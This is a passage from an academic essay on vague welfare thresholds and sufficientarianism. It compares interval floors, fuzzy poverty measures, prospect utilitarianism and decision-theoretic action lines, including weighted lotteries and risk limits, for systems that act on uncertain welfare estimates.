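Suppose the range runs from 10 to 50. At any line from 10 to 11, (11, 11) has nobody below and (9, 10000) has one person below. At any line above 11, (11, 11) has two people below and (9, 10000) still has one. Neither distribution is better, because the ranking depends on the line. They are not equally good either. If they were, raising both people in (11, 11) to 12 should make that distribution better than (9, 10000), but the ranking would still depend on the line.

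Cato proves that extreme sacrifices can always be avoided this way: whenever using a single line requires a huge loss for a small gain, some range containing that line does not. The proof extends the range upwards until both people are below its top. The range is therefore chosen to fit the case, but a designer has to fix it in advance, and every fixed range still requires some extreme sacrifices. With the range from 10 to 50, (51, 51) is better than (9, 10000), because it has nobody below any line. One person gains 42 points and the other loses 9,949, and the verdict would be the same if a billion people each lost that much.

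The range changes how much the poorer person must gain. One person's gain lowers the count at every line only if that person starts below the lowest line and finishes at or above the highest. A person just under 10 must gain about 40 points, the full width of the range, before absolute priority applies. Raising that person only to 30 doesn't change the count at lines above 30. (Several people can cover the range together. If one rises from 9 to 30 and another from 29 to 51, the count falls at every line.) Cato regards this as the right kind of absolute priority because it protects only gains that count on every reasonable reading of "enough".

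Cato's second result is that a wider range leaves more pairs undecided. If every line from 10 to 50 ranks a pair the same way, so does every line from 20 to 30, but the reverse is not always true. With a range from 20 to 30, (35, 40) is better than (15, 45). With a range from 10 to 50, the pair is undecided because a line at 42 ranks (15, 45) higher. So a designer who widens the range to avoid more extreme sacrifices can rank fewer pairs.

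The third result is that the ranking is transitive. If *w* has fewer people than *v* below every line, and *v* has fewer than *u*, then *w* has fewer than *u*. Cato points out that transitivity rules out "money pumps", in which an agent pays for a series of apparent improvements and ends up where it began. It does so only for steps that the agent takes because it ranks one option above another. Consider three people and the range from 10 to 50:

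- (9, 60, 60) and (20, 20, 20) are undecided, because a line at 10 favours the latter and a line at 50 favours the former.
- (20, 20, 20) and (9, 9, 60) are undecided for the same reason.
- (9, 9, 60) is worse than (9, 60, 60) at every line.

A system that treats undecided pairs as free choices could move from the first of these distributions to (20, 20, 20) and then to (9, 9, 60). The result would be worse by the system's own standard, even though neither step moved to an option it ranked below the previous one. To prevent this, designers would have to make the system record the options it had already rejected, or add a rule for undecided pairs.

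### Undecided cases

The rule leaves more undecided than the example of the two people suggests. Suppose the range is 40 to 60 and a system could raise Omar from 50 to 59 without making anyone worse off. He is above 40 both before and after, so the count at that line does not fall, and the change is not an improvement under the rule. Used alone, the rule therefore never gives a system a reason to help people who are all in the borderline zone. If nobody is below 40, no change can be an improvement, because the count at the lowest line is already zero.

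The requirement of fewer people below *every* line is so strict that Cato's own example of a decided case fails it. The paper ranks (9, 15, 25, 100, 150) above (9, 9, 15, 40, 10000) for the range from 10 to 50. But each distribution has three people below a line of 30, so the requirement leaves the pair undecided.

Cato acknowledges that the answer to the extreme-sacrifice objection is passive. The rule neither recommends nor condemns the move from (9, 10000) to (11, 11). That may be enough for a philosopher who wants to avoid endorsing an absurd verdict, but an AI system that can make the transfer will either make it or not. If it leaves things as they are whenever the lines disagree, the result depends on where people happened to start, because the system would keep whichever of the two distributions it inherited.

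The ends of the range are also sharp. With *H* at 50.00, (50, 50) is better than (9, 10000), but raising *H* to 50.01 leaves the pair undecided. Cato argues for the two ends by noting that someone who has enough still has enough after a gain, and someone who does not have enough still does not after a loss. So the levels that definitely count as enough form an unbroken stretch with a lower limit, and the levels that definitely do not count form one with an upper limit. This conclusion holds if every level either definitely counts or does not, but higher-order vagueness puts that condition in doubt.

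Still, moving one end of a range has less serious effects than moving a single line. In Crisp's example, moving the floor from 21 to 25 reversed the verdict. Two overlapping ranges can never give opposite verdicts, because they share at least one line, and a verdict from either range must match the verdict at that line. Small mistakes about the ends can therefore create or remove a verdict, but they cannot turn "better" into "worse".

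Cato concedes that someone has to choose the ends of the range and that the proposal does not fully escape the objection that thresholds are arbitrary. As one option, Cato suggests using the lowest and highest thresholds we can imagine. If those are 5 and 95, a person just below 5 would have to gain about 90 points to receive absolute priority, so the rule would decide very little. Cato adds that there may be a more natural way to narrow the range but does not give one.

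### Two lines and unequal shortfalls

An interval floor differs from a floor with two thresholds, such as one for basic needs and another for contentment. A typical two-threshold rule prefers the distribution with fewer people below the lower line and breaks ties by the number below the upper line. This rule ranks every pair of distributions, but the extreme sacrifice occurs at both lines. With lines at 10 and 50, (11, 11) beats (9, 10000), and (51, 51) beats (49, 10000). An interval floor with the same endpoints leaves both pairs undecided.

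Checking only the two ends of a range is not enough, because the ranking can reverse in between. For example, (9, 15, 25, 100, 150) has fewer people below 10 and fewer below 50 than (9, 9, 40, 40, 10000), but more below 35. An exact check of the whole range is easy, because the count changes only at levels where somebody is. For two distributions of a million people each, a computer needs to compare the counts at no more than about two million lines. This makes it unnecessary to sample a finite number of lines, as Cato suggests out of worry that checking a continuous range may be impossible in practice.

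The headcount also doesn't measure how badly off people are below the range, so (−8, 8) and (0, 0) count as equally good when the range starts at 10. Cato offers a second version. For each line θ, it caps everyone's welfare at θ, gives more weight to gains at lower levels, and adds up the results. One distribution is better than another if its total is higher at every line. This ranks (0, 0) above (−8, 8). Another version, in the appendix, uses welfare above a line to break ties, so raising Omar from 50 to 59 without making anyone else worse off counts as an improvement.

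Both refinements bring back the problem that the range was meant to solve. Suppose the distribution changes from (9, 10000) to (11, 51). The poorer person gains 2 points, which raises the capped total at every line from 10 to 50. The richer person loses 9,949 points, but 51 is still above the whole range, so this loss doesn't lower any of those totals and (11, 51) counts as better. The plain interval headcount leaves this pair undecided, since each distribution has one person below a line of 30. A designer who wants the floor to respond to small gains among the worst off must again accept huge losses among the better off.

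### Graded floors and fuzzy poverty measures

Economists used ranges of poverty lines before they wrote explicitly about vagueness. Qizilbash, in *Philosophical Accounts of Vagueness, Fuzzy Poverty Measures and Multidimensionality*, distinguishes two older reasons for using them. Some economists wanted a margin of error because data on living standards are noisy, and others wanted conclusions that would hold under different value judgements. Qizilbash thinks the margin of error implicitly treats vagueness as ignorance of an exact cut-off, and objects that even perfect data would probably not reveal a non-arbitrary cut-off. Qizilbash also thinks that a range allowing for different values does not address vagueness, though value judgements can be imprecise too.

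The economist Amartya Sen connected vague concepts with incomplete rankings in his work on inequality. Qizilbash reports that Kaushik Basu objected to this as "all or nothing" because it allowed only a precise judgement or none. Basu thought there was room for imprecise judgements, and he expressed them with fuzzy sets, in which an object can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. Other economists then applied fuzzy sets to poverty.

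Andrea Cerioli and Sergio Zani made the first attempt to replace the single line with a gradient in 1990. They chose one income at or below which a person is definitely poor and another at or above which a person is definitely not poor, with the degree of poverty falling linearly between them. Rjumohan (2017), in *Fuzzy Set Theory*, gives an example based on an Indian rural poverty line of 27 rupees a day. Someone who spends less than 27 is poor to degree 1, and someone who spends more than 50 is poor to degree 0. In between, the degree is (50 − *x*)/23, where *x* is daily spending. A person spending 28 rupees is therefore poor to degree 0.96, one spending 35 to degree 0.65, and one spending 45 to degree 0.22. With a single line at 27, the person spending 28 would not count as poor at all.

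The same construction gives a graded floor for welfare. Let the degree to which a person lacks enough be 1 at or below 10, 0 at or above 50, and (50 − *w*)/40 for a welfare level *w* in between. Add up the degrees, and count the distribution with the lower total as better. In (9, 10000) the degrees are 1 and 0, for a total of 1. In (11, 11) each person has a degree of 39/40, for a total of 1.95. So (9, 10000) is better, and the three rules give three different verdicts:

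| Rule | (9, 10000) | (11, 11) | Better distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 10 | 1 person below | Nobody below | (11, 11) |
| Interval floor, 10 to 50 | 1 person below every line | Nobody below lines up to 11, 2 people below higher lines | Neither |
| Graded floor, 10 to 50 | Total of 1 | Total of 1.95 | (9, 10000) |

The graded verdict depends on the width of the gradient. If "not having enough" fell from 1 at 10 to 0 at 12, a person at 11 would have a degree of 0.5, and the distributions would tie. A narrower gradient would favour (11, 11), as the line at 10 does. The verdict still flips at some width, but the totals are equal there, so a small mistake about the gradient near that point does little harm.

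A graded headcount should not be used to measure how badly off people are. A person at 1 and a person at 9 both lack enough to degree 1, so raising somebody from 1 to 9 does not change the total. Raising somebody from 11 to 12 lowers it by 0.025. A system that minimised this total would neglect the most miserable people in favour of those already inside the gradient, unless it could lift the most miserable above 10. Qizilbash warns that people often confuse the degree to which someone is poor with the depth of their poverty. Measuring depth usually requires an exact line to measure from, so it does not represent the vagueness.

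Bruno Cheli and Achille Lemmi objected in 1995 that Cerioli and Zani's two end points were arbitrary. Their own "totally fuzzy and relative" measure takes its end points from the population, so that only the most deprived are definitely poor and only the least deprived are definitely not. Everyone else's degree of poverty depends on their position in the distribution. *Addressing the Interpretation and the Aggregation Problems* presents this approach as a way to avoid erasing the complexity of poverty by splitting the population into poor and non-poor.

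This avoids having to choose two arbitrary endpoints, but it suits a welfare floor badly. If one person in a country is at 70 and everyone else is at 90, the person at 70 lacks enough to degree 1. If everyone else fell to 60, that person would fully have enough, even though their own life hadn't changed. A floor is meant to be something everyone could reach at the same time, and a purely relative measure loses that.

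### Averaging over many lines

Shorrocks and Subramanian prove in *Fuzzy Poverty Indices* that, under certain conditions, each family of ordinary poverty indices has exactly one graded counterpart. Its value is the expected value of the ordinary indices over many poverty lines, and it inherits their main properties.

In the two-person example, if the line is drawn at random between 10 and 50, with every level equally likely, a person at 11 falls below it with probability 39/40. The expected number of people below the line is therefore 1.95 in (11, 11) and 1 in (9, 10000), which are the graded totals. The interval and graded floors thus use the same lines, but the interval floor requires the same result at every line, while the graded floor averages the results.

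The average depends on how much weight each line gets. Equal weights give a straight gradient, while more weight on lines near 30 gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest there. A designer who replaces a single number with a curve has to defend the curve's whole shape. An epistemicist, who thinks there is one true line, can treat the weights as probabilities that the true line lies at each level. A supervaluationist thinks there is no true line, so it is less obvious what could make one set of weights correct.

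Averaging also works for shortfalls. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 50, a person whose welfare *w* is in that range has an expected shortfall of (50 − *w*)²/80. This is 20 for a person at 10, 5 for a person at 30 and 0 for a person at 50. One more point of welfare reduces the expected shortfall by 1 for anyone below 10, by about 0.5 for someone at 30, and by almost nothing for someone just under 50. Unlike the graded headcount, this measure gives weight to gains among the people at the bottom. In a comparison based on simulated samples of European household data, Crescenzi and Mori (2025, *On the estimation of fuzzy poverty indices using official survey data*) also emphasise the close link between fuzzy indices and the ordinary headcount and poverty gap.

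A gradient solves the problem of unequal treatment only where the response can be graded too. If a person lacks enough to degree 0.3, a system could pay 30 percent of the full benefit, but it cannot block 30 percent of a ruinous contract. For all-or-nothing choices like this, the designers must pick a degree at which the system steps in. If they pick 0.5 on the gradient from 10 to 50, the system has an action line at 30 and treats people at 29.99 and 30.01 as differently as a sharp floor would.

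### Qizilbash's objections and alternative

Qizilbash doubts that the degrees in fuzzy measures have a clear meaning. If John and Jim are both very tall, it is simply true that each is tall, and John being taller than Jim does not make it truer of him. A defender could say that extra height makes "tall" truer only in borderline cases, but Qizilbash sees no reason why the idea should apply only there. Exact degrees also fit poorly with higher-order vagueness.

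The difficulties are worse when poverty has several dimensions. Fuzzy measures usually give each dimension a weight and add up the weighted degrees of poverty. This requires a degree of 0.6 in health to be comparable with a degree of 0.6 in housing. The method also requires a settled list of dimensions, though people may disagree about whether friendship, for example, belongs on it. Under this method, a person is definitely poor overall only if they are definitely poor in every dimension. With equal weights on health, education and housing, someone who is starving and illiterate but lives in a fine house is poor to a degree of only 0.67. Qizilbash finds this implausible because a starving person is clearly poor, whatever their housing.

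The alternative that Qizilbash develops starts from supervaluationism. An admissible way of making "poor" precise consists of a list of dimensions and a range of critical levels for each. A dimension that appears on every admissible list is a core dimension. People then fall into three groups:

- A person at or below the lowest critical level in any core dimension is core poor.
- A person at or above the highest critical level in every admissible dimension is non-poor.
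- Everyone else is at the margins of poverty.

If nutrition is a core dimension, the starving person is core poor however good the house is. Fuzzy measures are still useful because they can show what share of the critical levels a person falls short of. Qizilbash calls this "vulnerability" and distinguishes it from the word's usual meaning in economics, the risk of becoming poor after some event. Suppose the critical levels for health run from 40 to 60 and a woman's health is at 42. She is poor on nine-tenths of the range, and would be even if her health were certain never to change.

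This gives the degrees a meaning without requiring degrees of truth, and it handles the case of a starving person better than a weighted sum does. But speaking of "nine-tenths of the range" assumes that equal distances along the scale are equal shares of the admissible meanings, which is again a choice of weights. Qizilbash follows the philosopher Kit Fine in treating "admissible" as itself vague. This allows for higher-order vagueness but does not help an engineer who has to enter the lowest level as a number. The scheme also leaves open what anyone owes people at the margins.

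### Whether a gradient is still a floor

Critics can object that replacing a sharp floor with a gradient abolishes the floor. Prioritarianism, the main rival to sufficientarianism, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The weight it gives to benefits usually declines smoothly as welfare rises, with no special level. The expected-shortfall measure works the same way between 10 and 50, where the weight on each extra point falls steadily from 1 to 0. It keeps a floor only in that extra welfare above 50 counts for nothing.

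But the flat part above 50 still permits extreme sacrifices. The graded headcount ranked (9, 10000) above (11, 11) only because the richer person in (11, 11) was within the gradient. If that person is at 50 instead, the graded totals are 1 for (9, 10000) and 0.975 for (11, 50), so (11, 50) is better, even though one person loses 9,950 points to give another 2. The expected-shortfall measure gives the same ranking. As long as the weight above 50 is zero, any gain below 50 outweighs every loss that leaves people at or above 50.

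A small positive weight would prevent this. If each point above 50 counted for 0.001, the richer person's loss would be 9.95. The poorer person's gain, measured by expected shortfall, is worth about 2, so (9, 10000) would be better. But then benefits would matter at every level, and a system would again have a reason to move people from 85 to 86. Designers who smooth the line must therefore either accept some extreme sacrifices or give up the stopping point that made a floor attractive.

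The philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji's version of sufficiency lies between these positions. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, he describes a privileged level of well-being such that benefits to people below it have at least some priority, though not necessarily absolute priority, over benefits to people above it. According to Cato, the weights in Benbaji's theory change at a finite number of thresholds. With a single threshold, this is the finite extra weight that Knight recommends. If each point counts for 3 below a floor at 50 and for 1 above it, a person's contribution to the total has a kink at 50 but no jump. Misplacing the floor by one point changes the value of any one person's gain or loss by at most 2.

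Cato describes this as a version of prioritarianism with abrupt changes in weight, and its verdicts are often similar to those of the classical priority view. But on the classical view, a person at 60 has some priority over a person at 90 because they are worse off. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Benbaji holds that benefiting someone has special importance only if that person is badly off, so neither of these two has priority. His view keeps one important feature of a floor, that inequalities among people who are doing well do not matter, but it sets no level above which benefits stop counting.

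### Prospect utilitarianism

Another proposal keeps the threshold but builds it into each person's utility. *Prospect utilitarianism* (Chung, 2017) borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Chung sets the reference point at the resources a person needs to function adequately as a normal human being. Extra resources produce more utility the closer the person is to that point, and losses below it hurt more than equal gains above it help. The best distribution is the one with the highest total utility.

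In a toy version of the theory, let *x* be a person's resources minus the amount needed for adequate functioning, and let utility be √*x* when *x* is positive and −2√(−*x*) when it is negative. Suppose two people need 10 units each and only 10 units are available. Giving all of them to one person produces utilities of 0 and −6.3, for a total of −6.3. An equal split leaves both people 5 units short, for a total of −8.9, so it is better to bring one person up to the threshold. Many philosophers want this answer in lifeboat cases, where an equal division of supplies would kill everyone. The theory gives it without any jump in value, since utility rises steeply but continuously near the threshold.

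However, the same shape gives less weight to people far below the threshold. Davies (2022), in *The Prospects for ‘Prospect Utilitarianism’*, imagines resources that could go to either Kate or Josiah. They would save Kate's life and bring her to the level Josiah will have without help, which is moderately far from adequate functioning. Alternatively, they would bring Josiah much closer to adequate functioning, though still short of it. In the toy version, suppose the resources would take Kate from 9 units short to 5, or Josiah from 5 units short to 1. Kate's utility would rise by 1.5 and Josiah's by 2.5, so the resources would go to Josiah and Kate would die, whereas a prioritarian gradient would favour Kate.

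Davies also argues that prospect theory does not put the reference point where Chung needs it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the same wealth can mean poverty to one person and riches to another, depending on what each already has. They also noted that the value of money may rise very steeply near $60,000 for someone who needs that amount to buy a house. If a person's reference point moves up to a life of luxury, prospect utilitarianism could favour that person over somebody much worse off. Chung could stipulate that the reference point is adequate functioning, but would then lose the psychological evidence for it. Adequate functioning is also about as vague as "enough", so it would still be unclear where to place the smooth curve.

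### The value of continuity

Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, defend continuity on practical grounds. They argue that nobody can measure welfare exactly, and that in a theory with jumps, a trivial error can produce a very different moral judgement.

Davies replied to Chung that sufficientarians can accept continuity in general while rejecting it for welfare, because two outcomes that are almost identical in welfare may differ greatly in something else that matters, such as whether people chose their own lives. Cato and Chung answer that this shows only that welfare is not all that matters. If the floor is a level of autonomy instead, they argue, the judgement jumps at that level. They prove that the headcount rule breaks continuity whatever mixture of welfare and other goods it counts.

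They give a similar answer to Nielsen's proposal that a floor should mark the point at which a satiable value is fully met. Autonomy could level off after rising smoothly with a person's resources, or after jumping by 100 points at the threshold. It is satiable in both cases, so satiability doesn't require or justify a jump.

In lifeboat cases, a continuous rule can choose an outcome in which everyone dies. In an example from Cato and Chung, the threshold is 10 and the options are (10, 2, 1) and (9, 8, 8). The total shortfall is 17 in the first and 5 in the second, so a rule that minimises shortfall favours (9, 8, 8). If 10 is the level needed to survive, nobody in that option lives. To prefer (10, 2, 1), the rule must add a penalty for each person below the threshold. Two people are below it in (10, 2, 1) and three in (9, 8, 8), so the penalty must exceed 12 points, which makes a person's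 contribution jump by more than 12 points at the threshold. Cato and Chung prove that this kind of rule is always discontinuous if it gives any credit for reaching the threshold. They recommend prospect utilitarianism to anyone who wants to save some of the people without a jump, though Cato does not share the view that saving some is the right answer.

Measurement error is a stronger argument for gentle slopes than for continuity. A gradient that falls from 1 at 49.9 to 0 at 50.1 is continuous, but if estimates have a standard deviation of 4 points, it behaves almost exactly like a line at 50. A gradient that falls from 1 at 10 to 0 at 50 changes by only 0.1 over the same 4 points. Noisier estimates therefore require a gentler gradient.

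## Formal models of acting on an uncertain welfare estimate

For all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to block a contract, a system needs an action line, the estimated welfare level at which it starts to intervene. This line is usually not at the floor. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, derives it from the floor, the size of the error in the estimate and how bad each possible mistake would be.

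### From an estimate to an action line

Suppose a system's best estimate of a person's welfare is *m*, with normal error of standard deviation *s*. The person's true welfare is then *m* + *sZ*, where *Z* is a random number from the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The person is below the floor when *m* + *sZ* < θ, which is the same as *Z* < (θ − *m*)/*s*. The chance of this is

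Φ((θ − *m*)/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that *Z* is less than *x*. With a floor at 50 and *s* = 6, the chance is 50 percent for someone estimated at 50, about 16 percent at 56 and about 2 percent at 62.

The best estimate may differ from the instrument's reading, because a low reading is more likely to be a measurement error when most people are doing well. Suppose welfare in the population follows a bell curve around 70 with a standard deviation of 15, and an instrument with *s* = 6 gives a reading of 50. Combining the two gives a best estimate of 52.8 with a remaining error of 5.6, so the chance of being below 50 is 31 percent, rather than the 50 percent implied by the reading alone.

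Let *A* be the harm of leaving someone below the floor unaided and *B* the harm of interfering with someone who has enough. If *p* is the chance that the person is below the floor, doing nothing has an expected harm of *pA* and stepping in has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*B*. Stepping in is better when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). If leaving someone unaided is four times as bad as needless interference, the system should act whenever *p* exceeds 0.2.

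Since Φ(−0.84) is about 0.2, the action line is at θ + 0.84*s*. With a floor at 50, the system acts when the welfare estimate is below about 55 if *s* = 6, 52.5 if *s* = 3, and 50 if there is no error. The gap between the action line and the floor is a safety margin proportional to the error.

A designer who worries more about paternalism sets the action line below the floor instead of above it. If needless interference is four times as bad as neglect, the system should act only when the chance that the person is below the floor exceeds 0.8, which puts the action line at about 45 when *s* = 6. The two designers' lines are then 10 points apart. The gap would be 5 points with *s* = 3, and with perfect measurement both lines would be at 50. Some disputes that seem to be about the floor may therefore be about which mistake is worse, and those disputes shrink as measurement improves.

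More precise measurement also reduces both kinds of mistake. With the 4-to-1 ratio in favour of helping, a person whose true welfare is 60 has a 20 percent chance of needless interference when *s* = 6 and less than 1 percent when *s* = 3. For a person at 48, the same reduction in *s* raises the chance of getting help from 88 to 93 percent.

The calculation treats missing someone at 49 as just as bad as missing someone at 10. A more realistic version could assign a loss of 1 to each point of unaddressed shortfall and a loss of 2 to any intervention. With perfect measurement, the system would then act below 48, because leaving a smaller shortfall alone causes less loss than intervening. With *s* = 6, it would act on estimates below about 50.8, where the expected shortfall is 2 points.

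### Adding vagueness

So far the floor has been exact. If a charter promises only "enough", there are many admissible lines. Suppose we represent them by a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of τ, and treat the true line as though it were a random draw from this curve. With τ = 4, almost 99 percent of the weight lies between 40 and 60. If the draw is independent of the measurement error, the variances add up, and the chance that a person is below the line is

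Φ((θ − *m*)/√(*s*² + τ²)).

The action line moves to θ + 0.84√(*s*² + τ²). Keeping the 4-to-1 ratio and a centre of 50 gives these values:

| Measurement error *s* | Action line with an exact floor (τ = 0) | Action line with a vague floor (τ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55.0 | 56.1 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 53.4 |

Better measurement reduces the error in the welfare estimate but not the vagueness of the floor, so even a perfect instrument leaves a margin of 3.4 points. Halving the error from 6 to 3 lowers the action line by 1.9 points, but reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers the line by only 0.1. Once the error is small compared with the spread of admissible lines, a better instrument hardly affects where the system acts.

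When the welfare estimate has no error, the formula describes a graded floor that follows an S-shaped curve. This is consistent with Shorrocks and Subramanian's finding that a graded index can be the expected value of ordinary indices. But philosophers disagree about whether it is legitimate to treat a spread of admissible lines as a probability distribution.

Epistemicists can accept the calculation most easily, because they think there is one true line in an unknown place and so treat uncertainty about it as ordinary uncertainty. But as Williams points out in *Indeterminate Oughts*, they still have to decide whether ignorance of where "enough" begins is ignorance about fact or about morality. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if a vague condition holds and 0 if it does not, the case is borderline, and the alternative action has an expected value of 0.8. Someone who treats the condition as a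 question of fact, and is evenly divided about it, gives the outcome an expected value of 0.5 and chooses the alternative. If the ignorance is about morality, Williams thinks people should leave it out of such calculations. The outcome is then worth 1 or 0 and nobody can tell which, so nobody knows which action to choose. Applied to a floor, the moral reading would mean replacing the spread τ with a true θ that the designer cannot find. Williams leans towards the factual reading but knows of no compelling argument for either.

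The calculation looks odd to anyone who thinks that borderline cases have no hidden answer. Williams imagines someone who remembers exactly what they said to Mary at a party, and whose words were a borderline case of promising to vote for her. They have nothing left to find out, so it seems out of place to wonder whether they really promised or to look for more evidence. The same applies to Omar, whose welfare is known to be 50.00. The formula gives a 50 percent chance that he lacks enough, but no discovery could confirm it.

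Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers how to act if averaging is a mistake. A selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. Alpha can invest in Omega by giving up a party now, which would make Omega rich. Investing is worth 100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he is not, while refusing is worth 10 if he is Omega and −90 if he is not. If the machine simply gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving, the expected values would be 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. When there is no fact about whether he survives, there is no obvious way to combine the numbers.

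Williams argues that a fixed tipping point, at which Alpha invests if the reward is large enough, suits epistemicists and degree theorists. Other philosophers who keep classical logic have more reason to accept inconstant behaviour, in which Alpha sometimes takes an offer and sometimes refuses the same one. On one interpretation, when Alpha has to act, he makes a genuine but arbitrary judgement about whether he is Omega. Inconstancy is tolerable in one man's investments but much less tolerable in a public system, where two people at 50.00 would be treated differently for no reason. Designers could make the arbitrary judgement once, by setting the floor at 47 and dropping τ. With *s* = 6, the action line would then be at about 52.

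A supervaluationist could also do the calculation separately for each admissible line and act only where all the results agree. With lines from 40 to 60 and *s* = 6, all the results favour stepping in when the estimate is below about 45 and staying out when it is above about 65. With *s* = 3 these limits are 42.5 and 62.5, and with no error they are 40 and 60. The undecided zone is 20 points wide in each case, so more precise measurement moves it but doesn't narrow it.

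Degree theorists can keep the formula but interpret it differently. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams describes a principle on which the strength of a belief should match the claim's average degree of truth across possible situations, weighted by their probability. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone fully lacks enough and a 50 percent chance that they lack enough to degree 0.5, the belief that they lack enough should have a strength of 0.75. Averaging an S-shaped gradient over normal error in this way produces exactly the formula with √(*s*² + τ²). To get an action line from it, a degree theorist must also assume that neglecting someone who lacks enough to degree 0.5 is half as bad as neglecting someone who fully lacks enough.

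### Sharp action lines from soft beliefs

The chance that a person is below the floor falls gradually as their estimated welfare rises. With *s* = 6 and τ = 4, raising the estimate by a hundredth of a point near the action line lowers the chance by about 0.0004. But the system stops stepping in once the chance falls below 0.2, which happens at an estimate of about 56.07. A person estimated at 56.08 can complain about the action line just as Ruth complained about the floor at 40.

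However, the line does less harm than a sharp floor with absolute priority. The expected costs of acting and not acting are equal at 56.07, so misplacing the line slightly makes little difference. If the system intervenes by mistake for someone estimated a point higher, the expected loss is less than a fifth of the cost of one needless intervention.

The 4-to-1 ratio is also hard to defend as an exact figure. If reasonable ratios run from 3 to 6, the action line for *s* = 6 and τ = 4 could be anywhere from 54.9 to 57.7. If the floor were exact and welfare were measured perfectly, the action line would be 50 whatever the ratio. With a vague floor, perfect measurement only narrows the range, to between 52.7 and 54.3, so the choice of ratio still matters.

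### Graded help and lotteries

A cash payment can rise smoothly with the probability *p* that someone is below the floor, but whether it should depends on how the loss from a mistake grows with its size. If paying a fraction *h* of the benefit incurs that fraction of the loss from needless help and leaves the rest of the loss from neglect, the expected loss is linear in *h*. It is then lowest at one end, so the system should pay everything or nothing. Graded payments make sense when large mistakes are disproportionately worse than small ones. If losses grow with the square of the mistake and neglect counts four times as much as needless help, the system minimises (1 − *p*)*h*² + 4*p*(1 − *h*)², and the best payment is *h* = 4*p*/(1 + 3*p*). This is half the benefit at *p* = 0.2, where the all-or-nothing rule switches, and 80 percent of it at *p* = 0.5. A small change in the estimate then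 never changes the payment by much.

When help is indivisible, a system can instead vary each person's chance of receiving it. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends lotteries for goods too scarce to satisfy everyone with a claim. It builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, on which people with stronger claims should have better chances, but a stronger claim should not completely override a weaker one. If one patient has a 51 percent chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 49 percent chance, always giving it to the first patient leaves the other with no chance because of a two-point difference. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives the weaker claimant some recognition, even if they lose.

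Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when the claims are far apart. A patient with a 1 percent chance of survival, for example, should not win over one with a 99 percent chance. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the strongest claimants and holds a draw among people near the cut-off. They tested it on Swiss data from 2003, aiming to give job-search help and training to people who would otherwise be unemployed for at least a year. Of the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63 percent stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44 percent of everyone in the data who had received no assistance. Drawing lots for half the places lowered the 63 percent by only 0.8 percentage points, because the predictions were too weak for the exact ranking near the cut-off to matter much.

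They also tried a lottery that is closer to weighting people by their chance of being below a floor. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data and gave places outright to people whom all 11 put in the top quarter. People whom only some versions put there entered a draw, weighted by how many versions did. For one type of model, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a similar amount of randomising near the cut-off.

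Lotteries also help when a system repeatedly makes decisions about the same people. If an instrument always overestimates one person's welfare, an action line leaves that person out every month. A fresh lottery that gave them a 10 percent chance each month would have a 72 percent chance of reaching them within a year. Jain and colleagues find a similar benefit across several decision-makers. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, randomizing reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by over 20 percent, while lowering expected accuracy by 2 percent.

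But the argument depends on scarcity. Without scarcity, a lottery cannot do better than the option with the lower expected loss, because its own expected loss is an average of the expected losses from acting and not acting. Suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of being below the floor, and needless interference counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.5 from stepping in, 2 from staying out, and 1.25 from a lottery that gives each an equal chance. If the system has enough resources to help everyone at this level, a lottery would just deny help to some of them.

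Lotteries are also a poor fit for interference. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials, where each defendant is owed a judgement on the evidence and is not competing with the others. A person whose contract the system might block is in much the same position. A partial lottery also has sharp cutoffs. In the Swiss example, people between roughly the 62nd and 87th percentiles of predicted risk enter the draw, and about half of them win. Someone just below that range has no chance, so the lottery replaces one large jump in the chance of winning with two smaller ones.

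### Limits on the chance of falling short

A limit on risk may be easier to explain to the public than a ratio of the harm from neglect to the harm from needless interference. Designers could require the system to step in whenever someone's chance of being below the floor exceeds 5 percent. With an exact floor at 50, this puts the action line at about 59.9 when *s* = 6 and 54.9 when *s* = 3. A 1 percent limit puts it at about 64.0 and 57.0. The limit is a second arbitrary number, and changing it can move the action line by several points. It also rests on an unstated judgement about the two harms, since the earlier calculation gives a 5 percent limit if neglect is 19 times as bad as needless interference.

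Limits cause more trouble when designers combine them with absolute priority, so that the chance of someone falling below the floor outweighs every benefit once it exceeds the limit. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that actions that are each acceptable can then be forbidden in combination. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, and each of two profitable budget cuts would create a 4 percent chance that a different person falls below the floor. Either cut is acceptable, whether or not the system makes the other. Together they create a 7.8 percent chance that at least one person falls below, so making both is forbidden. In a large country, even a very cautious policy would exceed the limit.

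Applying the limit to each person separately avoids this but has worse results elsewhere. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in several ways, under a rule that no innocent person may face more than a 10 percent risk of being killed. The rule forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, but it permits destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million innocent people, because each person's risk was only 10 percent. A welfare system with the same limit could push a randomly chosen tenth of the population below the floor if the benefits to everyone else were large enough.

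### Ex-ante and ex-post sufficiency

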